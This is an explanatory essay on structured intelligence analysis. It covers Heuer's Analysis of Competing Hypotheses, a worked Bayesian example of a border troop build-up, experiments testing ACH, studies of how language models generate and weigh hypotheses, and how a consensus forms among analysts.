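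For high-stakes assessments, the most defensible order is probably a combination. In the border example, the analyst would start from 55%, 30% and 15%, adjust for the current evidence and record the result. The AI adviser would then ask questions without giving numbers, such as which of the 40 past cases most resembles this one. It would then show its own estimate, produced in a session that had not seen the analyst's. Because people who answer first tend to dismiss good advice along with bad, the analyst should have to explain any large gap between the two estimates in writing, even without changing their own.

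## Weighing competing hypotheses against the evidence

The analyst in the border case has a first estimate based on past build-ups and now has to decide how far each report on the current one should move it. According to Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, most analysts pick the explanation they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several explanations. Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to break this habit. It is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, and probably the one researchers have tested most.

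### The eight steps of ACH

An analyst who follows the procedure does the following:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a table (Heuer calls it a matrix) with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
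4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart to a separate list.
5. Go down each column and draw a tentative conclusion, trying to disprove hypotheses and not to prove them.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
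8. Say in advance which future events would suggest that the judgment is wrong.

Few people can remember how each report bears on each of five hypotheses, so the analyst records this in a table with a row for each report and a column for each hypothesis. Working across the rows also makes the analyst compare every report with the unwelcome hypotheses.

The list in step 1 matters because weighing the listed hypotheses cannot reveal one that was left out. Heuer wants analysts to keep a hypothesis until they have evidence against it, even if they have none for it. His example is India, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after the US intelligence services had reported no indication that it would do so soon. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no indications. An analyst who had listed a concealed test as a hypothesis would have had to ask whether US intelligence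 could detect hidden preparations.

Step 4 depends on the idea of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence much more probable under one hypothesis than another. A doctor can conclude from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause fever. Tents and fuel trucks at the border are like the fever, because an army needs them whether it is planning an exercise, coercion or an attack.

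Step 5 is the most disputed. Heuer told analysts to look for the minuses in the table, which mark evidence against a hypothesis, and to treat the hypothesis with the fewest as probably the most likely. He reasoned that a long list of supporting evidence proves little because the same evidence may also support a rival hypothesis, while one contrary item may be enough to reject a hypothesis.

Trainers and software developers later turned this advice into a formula. For each hypothesis, the analyst rates every item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and adds up only the negative ratings. Suppose the ratings for five items are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 under hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 under hypothesis B. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks first, although hardly any evidence supports it. Heuer was more careful, calling the count of minuses a rough ranking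 and warning that the analyst has to make the decision rather than read it off the matrix.

### The border case worked both ways

Suppose the file contains three reports: satellite images show field hospitals with blood supplies near the border, the government announced maneuvers two months ago, and it has not called up its reservists. The analyst estimates how probable each report would be if the troops were there for an exercise, for coercion or for an attack. The table gives invented estimates, each followed by an ACH rating in parentheses.

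| | Exercise | Coercion | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Blood supplies near the border | 0.10 (−2) | 0.20 (−1) | 0.80 (+2) |
| Maneuvers announced in advance | 0.90 (+2) | 0.60 (0) | 0.60 (0) |
| No call-up of reservists | 0.95 (+2) | 0.80 (+1) | 0.40 (−1) |
| **ACH score** | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Result of Bayes' rule** | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for combining a first estimate with new evidence:

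P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical line means "given". The analyst multiplies each first estimate by the probabilities below it in the table. This gives 0.55 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.0470 for the exercise, 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.0288 for coercion, and 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.0288 for an attack. These add up to 0.1046, which is P(evidence). Dividing each product by that sum makes the three probabilities add up to 100% again.

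The analyst can also take the reports one at a time. The blood supplies raise the estimated chance of an attack from 15% to 51%. The announcement lowers it to 46%, and the missing call-up lowers it to 27.5%. The order does not affect the final figures.

ACH gives a very different ranking. It puts the exercise last, with a score of −2, and cannot separate coercion from an attack.

The disagreement about the exercise comes from its base rate. If all three hypotheses had started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would also have put the exercise last, but only narrowly, at 23%, compared with 26% for coercion and 51% for an attack. But exercises are common, and the ACH table has no row for base rates.

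The tie between coercion and an attack has another cause. Together, the three reports are twice as probable under an attack as under coercion, mainly because of the blood supplies. The two hypotheses tie in ACH because its formula doesn't count the attack hypothesis's +2. They tie in the Bayesian calculation only because coercion started out twice as likely as an attack.

Adding up all the ratings, positive and negative, would not repair the formula. It would rank the exercise first in this case, with +2, but only by luck, because the reports on their own are slight evidence against an exercise.

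Counting penalties is also sound in itself, because taking the logarithm of each probability turns Bayes' rule into a sum of penalties. The logarithm is zero for a certainty and falls further below zero the less probable something is. The blood supplies then add a penalty of 2.3 points to the exercise, 1.6 to coercion and 0.2 to an attack. With the first estimates included, the total is 3.1 for the exercise and 3.5 for each of the other two, so the exercise ranks first. The ACH formula fails because it rounds too much, so that any item rated neutral or positive adds no penalty, whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.95.

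The Bayesian calculation assumes the reports are independent under each hypothesis. If we knew the troops were there to attack, learning about the blood supplies should not change how likely we thought a call-up was. This assumption is doubtful here, because a government careful to hide its preparations would probably hold back both.

Counting the same evidence twice can seriously distort an assessment. Suppose a second report of blood supplies arrives, based on the same satellite image as the first. It adds no new evidence, but an analyst who enters it as a new item will raise the estimated chance of an attack from 27.5% to 69%. In ACH, the same mistake moves the score in the exercise from −2 to −4. Neither method protects an analyst who hasn't noticed that the two reports have the same origin. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites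 an experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

The 45% also depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If blood supplies accompany 20% of exercises instead of 10%, the chance of an exercise rises to 62%. If they accompany 5%, it falls to 29%, below both alternatives. Dropping the ten smallest exercises from the list of past cases changes the first estimate to 40%, 40% and 20%, and the result to 31%, 35% and 35%. An accurate summary for the minister would be that all three explanations remain plausible and that much depends on how often this army takes blood supplies on exercises.

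ACH is just as sensitive, but the scores don't show it. If the analyst rated the blood supplies −2 for coercion instead of −1, an attack would rank first on its own. The guidance never defines "consistent", so it doesn't settle which rating is right. As Karvetski and Mandel point out, some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and others how well the two seem to match. The two probabilities can differ widely. For blood supplies and an attack, they are 80% and 51%.

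### How far to trust a source

The calculation so far takes the reports as true. If the report of blood supplies had come from an informant instead of satellite images, the analyst would also have to allow for the informant being wrong. NATO services use a two-part code for this. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. A number rates the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A report rated C3 comes from a fairly reliable source and is possibly true.

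Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates how likely a claim was to be accurate under three of these codes. The average answers were 83% for A1, 59% for C3 and 44% for F3. In earlier unpublished work, 82 intelligence experts gave 93%, 61% and 53%. On average, both groups treated A1 as less than certain and F3 as close to even odds.

If the informant is right 59% of the time, whether or not there are blood supplies, the probability of receiving this report is 0.43 under an exercise, 0.45 under coercion and 0.55 under an attack. The report is then only 1.3 times as probable under an attack as under an exercise, compared with eight times when the analyst could rely on it. Bayes' rule gives 70.5% for an exercise, 22.5% for coercion and 7% for an attack. An analyst who wrote "blood supplies" in the table and mentioned the C3 rating only in a footnote would have put the probability of an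 attack four times as high.

The software that most ACH users work with handles this more crudely. A "very inconsistent" rating subtracts 4 points from a hypothesis's score if the analyst considers the item highly credible and highly relevant, and 1 point if both are low. A claim that is as likely to be false as true should not change the score. Karvetski and Mandel found that when people using ACH considered a piece of evidence as likely to be false as true, they still gave it about a third of the weight they gave to evidence they considered certain.

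### What the experiments found

Heuer described ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and the *Tradecraft Primer* called it highly effective, but neither cited a test. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published one of the earliest tests in January 2000. According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), ACH helped his analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) overstates this mixed result, reporting that he found a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

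Cheikes and colleagues then tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They asked 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The choices were a crew member ramming the powder bags too hard, static electricity from friction, and a deliberate act by the gun captain. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Twelve participants had taken an ACH tutorial and filled in the table as they read. The other twelve filled in a table only after they had read all the evidence.

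Participants who were confident in a hypothesis tended to give more weight to later evidence for it and too little to evidence against it, though they rarely misread contrary evidence as favorable. Among people without experience as analysts, those using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) showed much less of this bias. The correlation between their confidence and their later ratings of evidence was 0.19, compared with 0.77 for those without ACH. Among former and serving analysts, ACH made no significant difference. ACH did not reduce anchoring either. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favored the ramming and sabotage hypotheses, but by the end the friction hypothesis had the least evidence against it. Participants with and without ACH still considered ramming the most likely.

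The positive result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. Critics and defenders of ACH have cited the study (Paul Lehner et al., 2008) since its journal publication.

Later experiments did not confirm the benefit. One tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence services, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence, but the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The possibility that a source was lying affected people's judgments of credibility most.

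In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students received information about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and others received general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and their ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty did not differ. This is a weak test of ACH because the students showed little bias for it to remove, and only about a third of those told about ACH reported using its table.

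The newest trial used a situation in which bias did appear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. They told each participant that the defense, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the victim's side. Using ACH made no significant difference to this gap or to participants' credibility ratings. The comparison group followed the standard German method, which also requires experts to test alternative hypotheses, but without a matrix. Because both groups had to consider alternatives, the trial did not test whether doing so helps. It suggests that the matrix adds little for people who already consider them.

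*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative experiment on accuracy. It involved 50 practicing British analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training before the task, and the other half received it afterward. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for the correct tribe and 31% for the runner-up.

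In the ACH group, 36% chose the correct tribe, compared with 33% in the untrained group. Guessing would have produced 25%. In the ACH group, 12% used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained group. About 80% of the ACH group gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could check.

The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points in the untrained group and 26 in the ACH group. Both differences between the groups could be due to chance.

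Parts of the procedure changed how people worked. In the ACH group, 92% identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 68% of the others, and 60% checked how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with 4%. They were also much better at judging which facts were useful. These differences are not surprising, since the instructions called for some of these steps, but they suggest that people can follow them. The analysts then had trouble combining the evidence. Those in the ACH group who judged the facts well were no more accurate than those who judged them badly.

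Karvetski and Mandel used a less tidy task, in which 227 participants had to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check with words such as "likely" and reports from two informants rated with NATO codes. The researchers asked what probability each participant attached to these terms, then applied Bayes' rule to that person's own numbers. Participants who used ACH and those who didn't agreed equally often with the calculation about which explanation was more likely. Both groups' estimates were also too close to 50%, differing from it by an average of 13 points when their own numbers implied 33.

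The six cases included pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped. Within these pairs, people's probabilities shifted by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it. The difference is small and only borderline significant, but a written procedure should have made people more consistent.

Other researchers tested whether the table's layout matters by showing 161 staff and students at a British university evidence with its ratings already filled in. Some saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, some saw them as rows, and some read ordinary text. People who saw the hypotheses as rows were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence, though the task had only two hypotheses. The row layout may have helped because it put everything about one hypothesis in a single line.

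A companion study gave similar tasks to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets. Two thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, which is what ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both considered how credible the evidence was, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did. These results could mean that analysts are less prone to confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. However, the participants were given the ratings, and Cheikes and colleagues found the bias in how people assign them.

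Following a fixed sequence of steps may also make reasoning worse. The agency behind the forecasting tournament funded an experiment in which online participants reasoned without help, with a technique that had a fixed order of steps, or with a more flexible system. Participants using the flexible system reasoned best. The fixed technique resembled ACH but had no matrix and took account of supporting evidence, so the result counts against rigid procedures in general more than against ACH.

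### The defenders' replies

Supporters of ACH can object that these tasks are artificial. The tribes experiment gave participants exact percentages and an informant who had taken a truth serum, and analysts have neither in real work. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should work better on a simple problem than on an ambiguous one, and Karvetski and Mandel found no benefit with vaguer evidence either.

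This answer is only partly convincing, because the experimenters gave participants a complete list of hypotheses. In real cases the correct explanation may be missing from the list, as it was for analysts who never considered that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons and kept quiet about it. Listing hypotheses (Step 1) might prevent such failures, but these experiments hardly tested that step. They do provide good evidence against the scoring formula.

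The samples are also small. The 3-point difference in the tribes experiment is compatible with anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 29. Still, the larger trials, with 159, 191 and 227 people, found no benefit either. Mandel, a critic of ACH, took part in several of the experiments, but other teams ran the ones with law students and expert witnesses. ACH may have a modest benefit that all of the experiments missed, but it is unlikely to have a large one.

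A further objection is that few people in these experiments used ACH properly. Only 5 of the 25 trained British analysts relied on contrary evidence alone, and 19 added up both supporting and contrary evidence. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it, which is what an agency that pays for training should care about. Official guidance also departs from the procedure. In a British defense handbook, ACH means scoring how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and adding up the scores.

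Defenders also value ACH as an audit trail that lets colleagues see how an analyst reached a judgment and where they disagree. Heuer put much weight on this, and it would have been useful in 2002, when assumptions about Iraq passed from one assessment to the next without their caveats. But the audit trail is useful only if it shows the reasoning that produced the conclusion. In the tribes experiment, 36% of the ACH group reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables, so a reviewer who read only those tables would have been misled. The conclusions of all 16 untrained analysts whom the researchers could check matched their preceding work.

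There is no good evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps teams argue productively. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with nine groups of three students, in which confirmation bias persisted and was stronger in groups whose members held similar views. All the groups used ACH, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Heuer argued in 2009 that researchers should judge techniques by the quality of the analysis, because accuracy is so hard to establish. That is fair for real intelligence questions, but it doesn't justify the scoring formula, which can rank hypotheses in the wrong order even when every rating is reasonable.

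### What an AI adviser should keep and what it should replace

An AI adviser should keep the full list of hypotheses, including those that nobody in the ministry currently believes. In the border case, this would include the possibility that the deployment is meant for a domestic audience. The adviser should mark which hypotheses have evidence against them and which merely lack supporting evidence. It should keep the table and show it to the analyst, with a source and a short reason for every entry. Placing the hypotheses in rows is worth trying, since it takes no extra effort.

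Analysts should replace the scoring formula with probabilities. Each cell would give the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which Heuer had already suggested as an optional refinement. The table then needs a row or column for the base rates, and an ordinary program can do the multiplication so that neither the analyst nor a language model has to estimate the result. Even if a model proposes the entries, the analyst should be able to change any of them and see the result at once.

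People can learn to reason this way. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, giving probabilities for two alternatives in each and then choosing between them. Only 53% consistently chose the alternative to which they had given the higher probability. After brief training with diagrams that split a population into groups and count the cases in each, 83% did. The training made their judgments more coherent, but nobody seems to have tested whether analysts who use Bayes' rule on real intelligence questions are right more often than those who use ACH. The probabilities they enter into Bayes' rule will also often be guesses.

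For that reason the software should not present a figure such as 45% on its own. It should flag items that may share a source and ask the analyst whether to treat them as one. It should then recalculate the result with each doubtful entry set higher and lower, and list the entries that change the ranking. In the border case, the first entry on that list would be how often this army takes blood supplies on exercises, which intelligence collectors may be able to find out.

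## Using a language model to generate and weigh hypotheses

The analyst in the border case has three explanations for the build-up and wants to know whether there is a fourth. Traditionally, the analyst would meet with colleagues to look for one. A language model can now propose dozens of explanations in a minute and rate each report against them, so an agency has to decide how much of each task to give the model.

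### Why people list more ideas alone

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, claimed in a 1957 book that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone if the group aims for quantity and holds back criticism. Experiments mostly showed the opposite. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that compared groups who talked together with the same number of people working alone. Researchers removed duplicate ideas and combined the rest from the people working alone. In 18 experiments, these people produced more ideas in total than the groups did. The other four experiments, all with pairs, found no difference. Results for the number of good ideas were less consistent.

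In one experiment, 60 psychology students in groups of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Groups talking around a table produced 56 different ideas on average, while four people working alone produced 106 between them. The rest sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else in their group was speaking. Groups that had to wait their turn produced 38 ideas if members could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Groups that could ignore the lights produced 103. Waiting therefore seems to explain most of the loss of ideas in groups that talk together, although each condition had only three groups. Lack of speaking time doesn't explain the loss, because talk filled only 73% of the group sessions.

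An analyst's hypotheses also have to fit the evidence. In *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) had people brainstorm while trying to work out a hidden rule. Again, individuals whose ideas were pooled brainstormed better than face-to-face groups of four, but their lead shrank as evidence accumulated. Brainstorming generally didn't help people find the rule, though participants thought it worked better in groups. Team members should therefore list their hypotheses separately and early, and shouldn't assume that a long list contains the right answer.

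### Why many sessions of one model are not a group

Pooling one explanation from each of 20 fresh sessions of a model works badly, though it is the obvious AI equivalent of pooling ideas from people working alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas from GPT-4o became much less diverse when each came from an independent session. People working alone bring different memories and training to a task, whereas fresh sessions of one model share the same training and have no record of the ideas the other sessions produced.

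*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes language models' limited range of ideas to a lack of variety between sessions and fixation within them. Giving each session a different persona increased the variety between sessions but made the fixation worse. Even when personas were combined with step-by-step reasoning, sessions added new categories of ideas at only about a third of the theoretical maximum rate. Pooling ideas from different models looks more promising, but the studies of both approaches concern consumer products, so the results may not carry over to foreign policy.

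Sessions of one model also repeat each other's mistakes. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers per question and looked at cases where the majority was wrong. The wrong answers tended to cluster on a single alternative. Whether more samples help depends on a simple margin:

margin = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *k* is the share of wrong answers that agree on the most popular error. If a model is right 40% of the time and 80% of its errors agree, the margin is 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.60 = −0.08, and more samples make the most popular wrong answer more likely to win. If a mixed panel of models is also right 40% of the time but only half of its errors agree, the margin is +0.10, and more samples make the correct answer more likely to win. Twenty sessions that all return "exercise" may therefore provide little more evidence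 than one.

### What HypoArena found

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues published HypoArena, the most relevant test of structured techniques with language models, in *Before the Action* (July 2026). They collected 988 expert documents, including scientific papers, analyses of company accounts, engineers' reports on computer failures and US government accident investigations. AI agents rewrote each document as a factual record without its conclusions, then checked the record for leaked conclusions. Human experts examined 60 of these cases and passed 92% of them.

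Fifteen models read the records and proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence. In the 625 scientific cases they had to give one hypothesis and a plan for testing it, while in the 363 investigative cases they could give several. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged the answers two at a time, in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The researchers converted its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. When the models used no techniques, the best and worst were more than 360 points apart.

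Each model also worked through the cases with a library of 12 techniques, and could choose which to run and in what order. The library came from a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. It included ACH, a chronology, a check of assumptions, and a premortem, in which the analyst supposes that the leading hypothesis is wrong and works out why. Weak models did not generally gain more from the techniques than strong ones, as the correlation between a model's strength and its gain was only −0.10 across all 15. However, the techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by nearly 60.

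The type of case mattered more. The techniques raised the average rating of 11 of the 15 models in the investigative fields but lowered the average rating of 12 in the scientific fields. The table shows the change for six models.

| Model | Investigative cases | Scientific cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +144 | +33 | +88 |
| GLM-5.1 | +72 | −34 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11 | +4 | +7 |
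| GPT-5.4 | +24 | −11 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −34 | −54 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15 | −101 | −58 |

Intelligence questions are more like accident investigations than research proposals, so the results favor structured techniques more than the overall averages suggest. However, the models chose their own techniques, so the results don't show which one helped. They also don't show whether asking for any other extra work would have helped as much.

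Zhong and colleagues also inspected some of the models' intermediate work and noticed a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model develops many plausible explanations but submits only a few. They saw this in several cases, particularly when the models used techniques, but did not count how often it happened. A chain of techniques probably encourages it, because each step passes its output to the next and some steps end in a ranking. In the border case, a model might list seven explanations but give the analyst only the top two, leaving out the possibility that the leader wants to impress a domestic audience. If a report about unrest in the capital arrived a week later, the table would have no row for the explanation the report supports.

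The judge's assessments may understate this problem. Its instructions include "Parsimony over proliferation", which helps avoid padding but can reward a model for dropping an unlikely hypothesis that an intelligence service should keep. The judge also assessed how well the evidence supported the hypotheses, not whether they were true.

The model's rankings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents ranked eighth of 31 entries when the model compared answers in pairs, but first when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

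Human experts made 1,500 comparisons in three fields. Their overall ranking of the models closely matched the judge's, though the match was much weaker in biomedicine than in finance. A second AI judge produced a similar ranking but agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons. Neither check tested whether the techniques helped, because the second judge saw only answers written without them and the experts' rankings do not compare answers with and without them. The gains and losses in the table therefore depend on one model's judgments.

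### How models weigh evidence

A model that rates reports against hypotheses should reach the same conclusion whatever order the reports arrive in, as it would under Bayes' rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over three rounds of evidence whether to convict a defendant. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. The order still mattered when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different task, where order changed the language model's final state but not that of a conventional statistical model.

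Models can also stick to a first answer. Shen and Yao asked two Qwen3 models for an immediate answer and then for an answer after step-by-step reasoning. When the first answer was wrong, the models repeated it after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and test. The rates were highest, around 60%, on problems about stories, which are closer to intelligence work than exam questions are.

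Self-review did not solve this. When the smaller model had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer, it chose the final one more than 95% of the time. It almost never picked the earlier answer when that answer was correct.

Longer reasoning may help more when new evidence contradicts the current conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but almost none when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length on one of the types.

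*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models search for evidence, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will never learn that the rule is "any increasing numbers". Models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and the models that did this more tended to find the rule less often.

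Two instructions designed for people helped some models. One asks the player to propose a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other asks the player to look for two complementary rules at once. In models that reasoned before answering, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In models that answered immediately, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. As in HypoArena, a technique can help one model and harm another.

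Models also misjudge how far to move a probability when they see new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models came closer to Bayes' rule, but every model tested moved too little. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked for a probability after each one. They found that every model moved too far. The worst, a Qwen3 model answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large in log-odds. At that rate, a report that should raise a probability from 50% to 67% would raise it above 99%.

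Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less than that. They were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%. The two studies used different tasks and measured belief differently, so an agency can't assume that its model always updates too little, or always too much, and can't rely on a fixed correction.

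Igoe and colleagues improved Qwen3's performance by training versions of it on tens of thousands of cases with known answers, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. However, the ability to rank hypotheses did not carry over to a field left out of the training. Intelligence services are unlikely to have that many resolved cases about foreign leaders' intentions.

### Dividing the work between model and program

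On this evidence, an AI adviser should use analytic techniques to widen the search in open investigations, and let a capable model reason freely when the task is to develop a single hypothesis. Because the effect of these techniques varies so much between models, the agency should test its own model with and without them on a set of old cases before making any technique compulsory. It should also finish listing hypotheses before pruning them. Several different models, and analysts working alone, can each produce a list, and nobody should rank the hypotheses until the lists are combined.

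Software can then do the arithmetic. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into a tree of smaller propositions and combines their scores with an algorithm. In the border case, a program would apply Bayes' rule to the model's entries. If the model rates each report in its own fresh session, the order of the reports cannot affect the result. But a session with only one report cannot reveal that two reports share a source, so another session has to check all the reports together for overlaps.

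The program should also reject probabilities of 0% and 100%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models' final probabilities roughly matched those calculated from their own inputs, but the inputs were often extreme. In one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning the model had treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses. If a model put the chance of seeing no call-up of reservists before an attack at 0%, the absence of a call-up would drop the probability of an attack to zero, and no later report could raise it. With a minimum entry of 1%, the probability would drop to 0.9%, and later reports could still raise it.

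The best evidence for doing the calculation in code comes from research on choosing what to find out next. Igoe and colleagues had a program estimate how much each possible experiment was likely to reduce uncertainty. The first experiment the program chose yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best model they asked to pick directly. Their specially trained model did no better than the others when asked to pick directly, so calibration alone did not produce the gain. An adviser could use the same calculation to suggest which question to send to intelligence collectors, though the probabilities would be much rougher.

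To prevent candidate compression, the program should keep the list of hypotheses outside the model's text and number each one when it first appears. The model may propose merging two hypotheses or setting one aside, but it has to name the evidence and give a reason. The program rejects a final draft that doesn't account for every number. The minister needs to read about only the few hypotheses that matter, while the analyst can open the full list and restore a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, an extension of ACH that keeps rival explanations open until one meets an explicit threshold for commitment.

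Other software makes the reasoning easier to inspect. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, linked related reports into trees and tested older models on three fictional cases used to train analysts. The system became better at separating relevant from irrelevant reports, but its reasoning remained superficial. *GroundWork* (2026) combines a newer model with a map of claims and evidence where an analyst can compare two rival five-year judgments. It was evaluated with example scenarios and expert feedback, which don't show whether the judgments become more accurate. Such gaps are common. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had paid much less attention to verification and decision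 support than to collection and analysis.

Even when a map or table is clear, the conclusion below it may not match, as happened with some analysts' ACH tables in the tribes experiment. *DERELAB* describes the same fault in models, which sometimes labeled a piece of evidence correctly but gave an inconsistent verdict in the same reply. A program can catch the simplest cases by comparing the ranking in the table with the ranking in the text.

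A harder test is to remove the evidence the draft calls decisive and ask the model again in a fresh session. In the border case, the calculated chance of an attack is 27.5% with the blood supplies and 5.5% without them. If the model's own estimate barely changes when they are removed, it depends mainly on something else, and the analyst should find out what before the draft goes any further.

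## Challenging a consensus among analysts

The analyst in the border case has finished a draft that puts the chance of an attack at 27.5%. Before it reaches the minister, other agencies and the colleagues who follow the country's army, economy and leadership have to agree to it. A sound minority view can easily disappear at this stage, and intelligence services have tried several procedures to prevent that.

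### How a consensus forms

Suppose three agencies put the chance of an attack at 10%, 25% and 50%. They won't accept each other's numbers, but they can all agree to say that an attack "remains possible". That statement is consistent with all three estimates, so the minister can't tell from it that one agency considers an attack as likely as not.

Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, described how this happens in an essay that Bruce reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016). Davis doubted that groupthink, in its original sense of a small, closed group prizing agreement, explained most of the failures he knew. Those failures usually involved many analysts from different offices, who often liked to argue. The CIA's chief of estimates in 1962 thought at least a thousand people had contributed to the judgment that the Soviet Union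 would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba.

Davis put more blame on seniority and on coordination, the process in which colleagues comment on a draft. Senior people who have worked on an issue the longest may act as if they own the accepted explanation. Davis admitted that he once delayed a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his own view of a country, and events soon proved him wrong. Coordination can do similar damage unintentionally. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that German reunification could no longer be ruled out. Well-informed colleagues each asked for a small change to avoid an overstatement, and a senior reviewer then cut nearly all of the argument from the key judgments. Once a group has spent days agreeing on a text, its members are also reluctant to reopen it when a new report conflicts with it.

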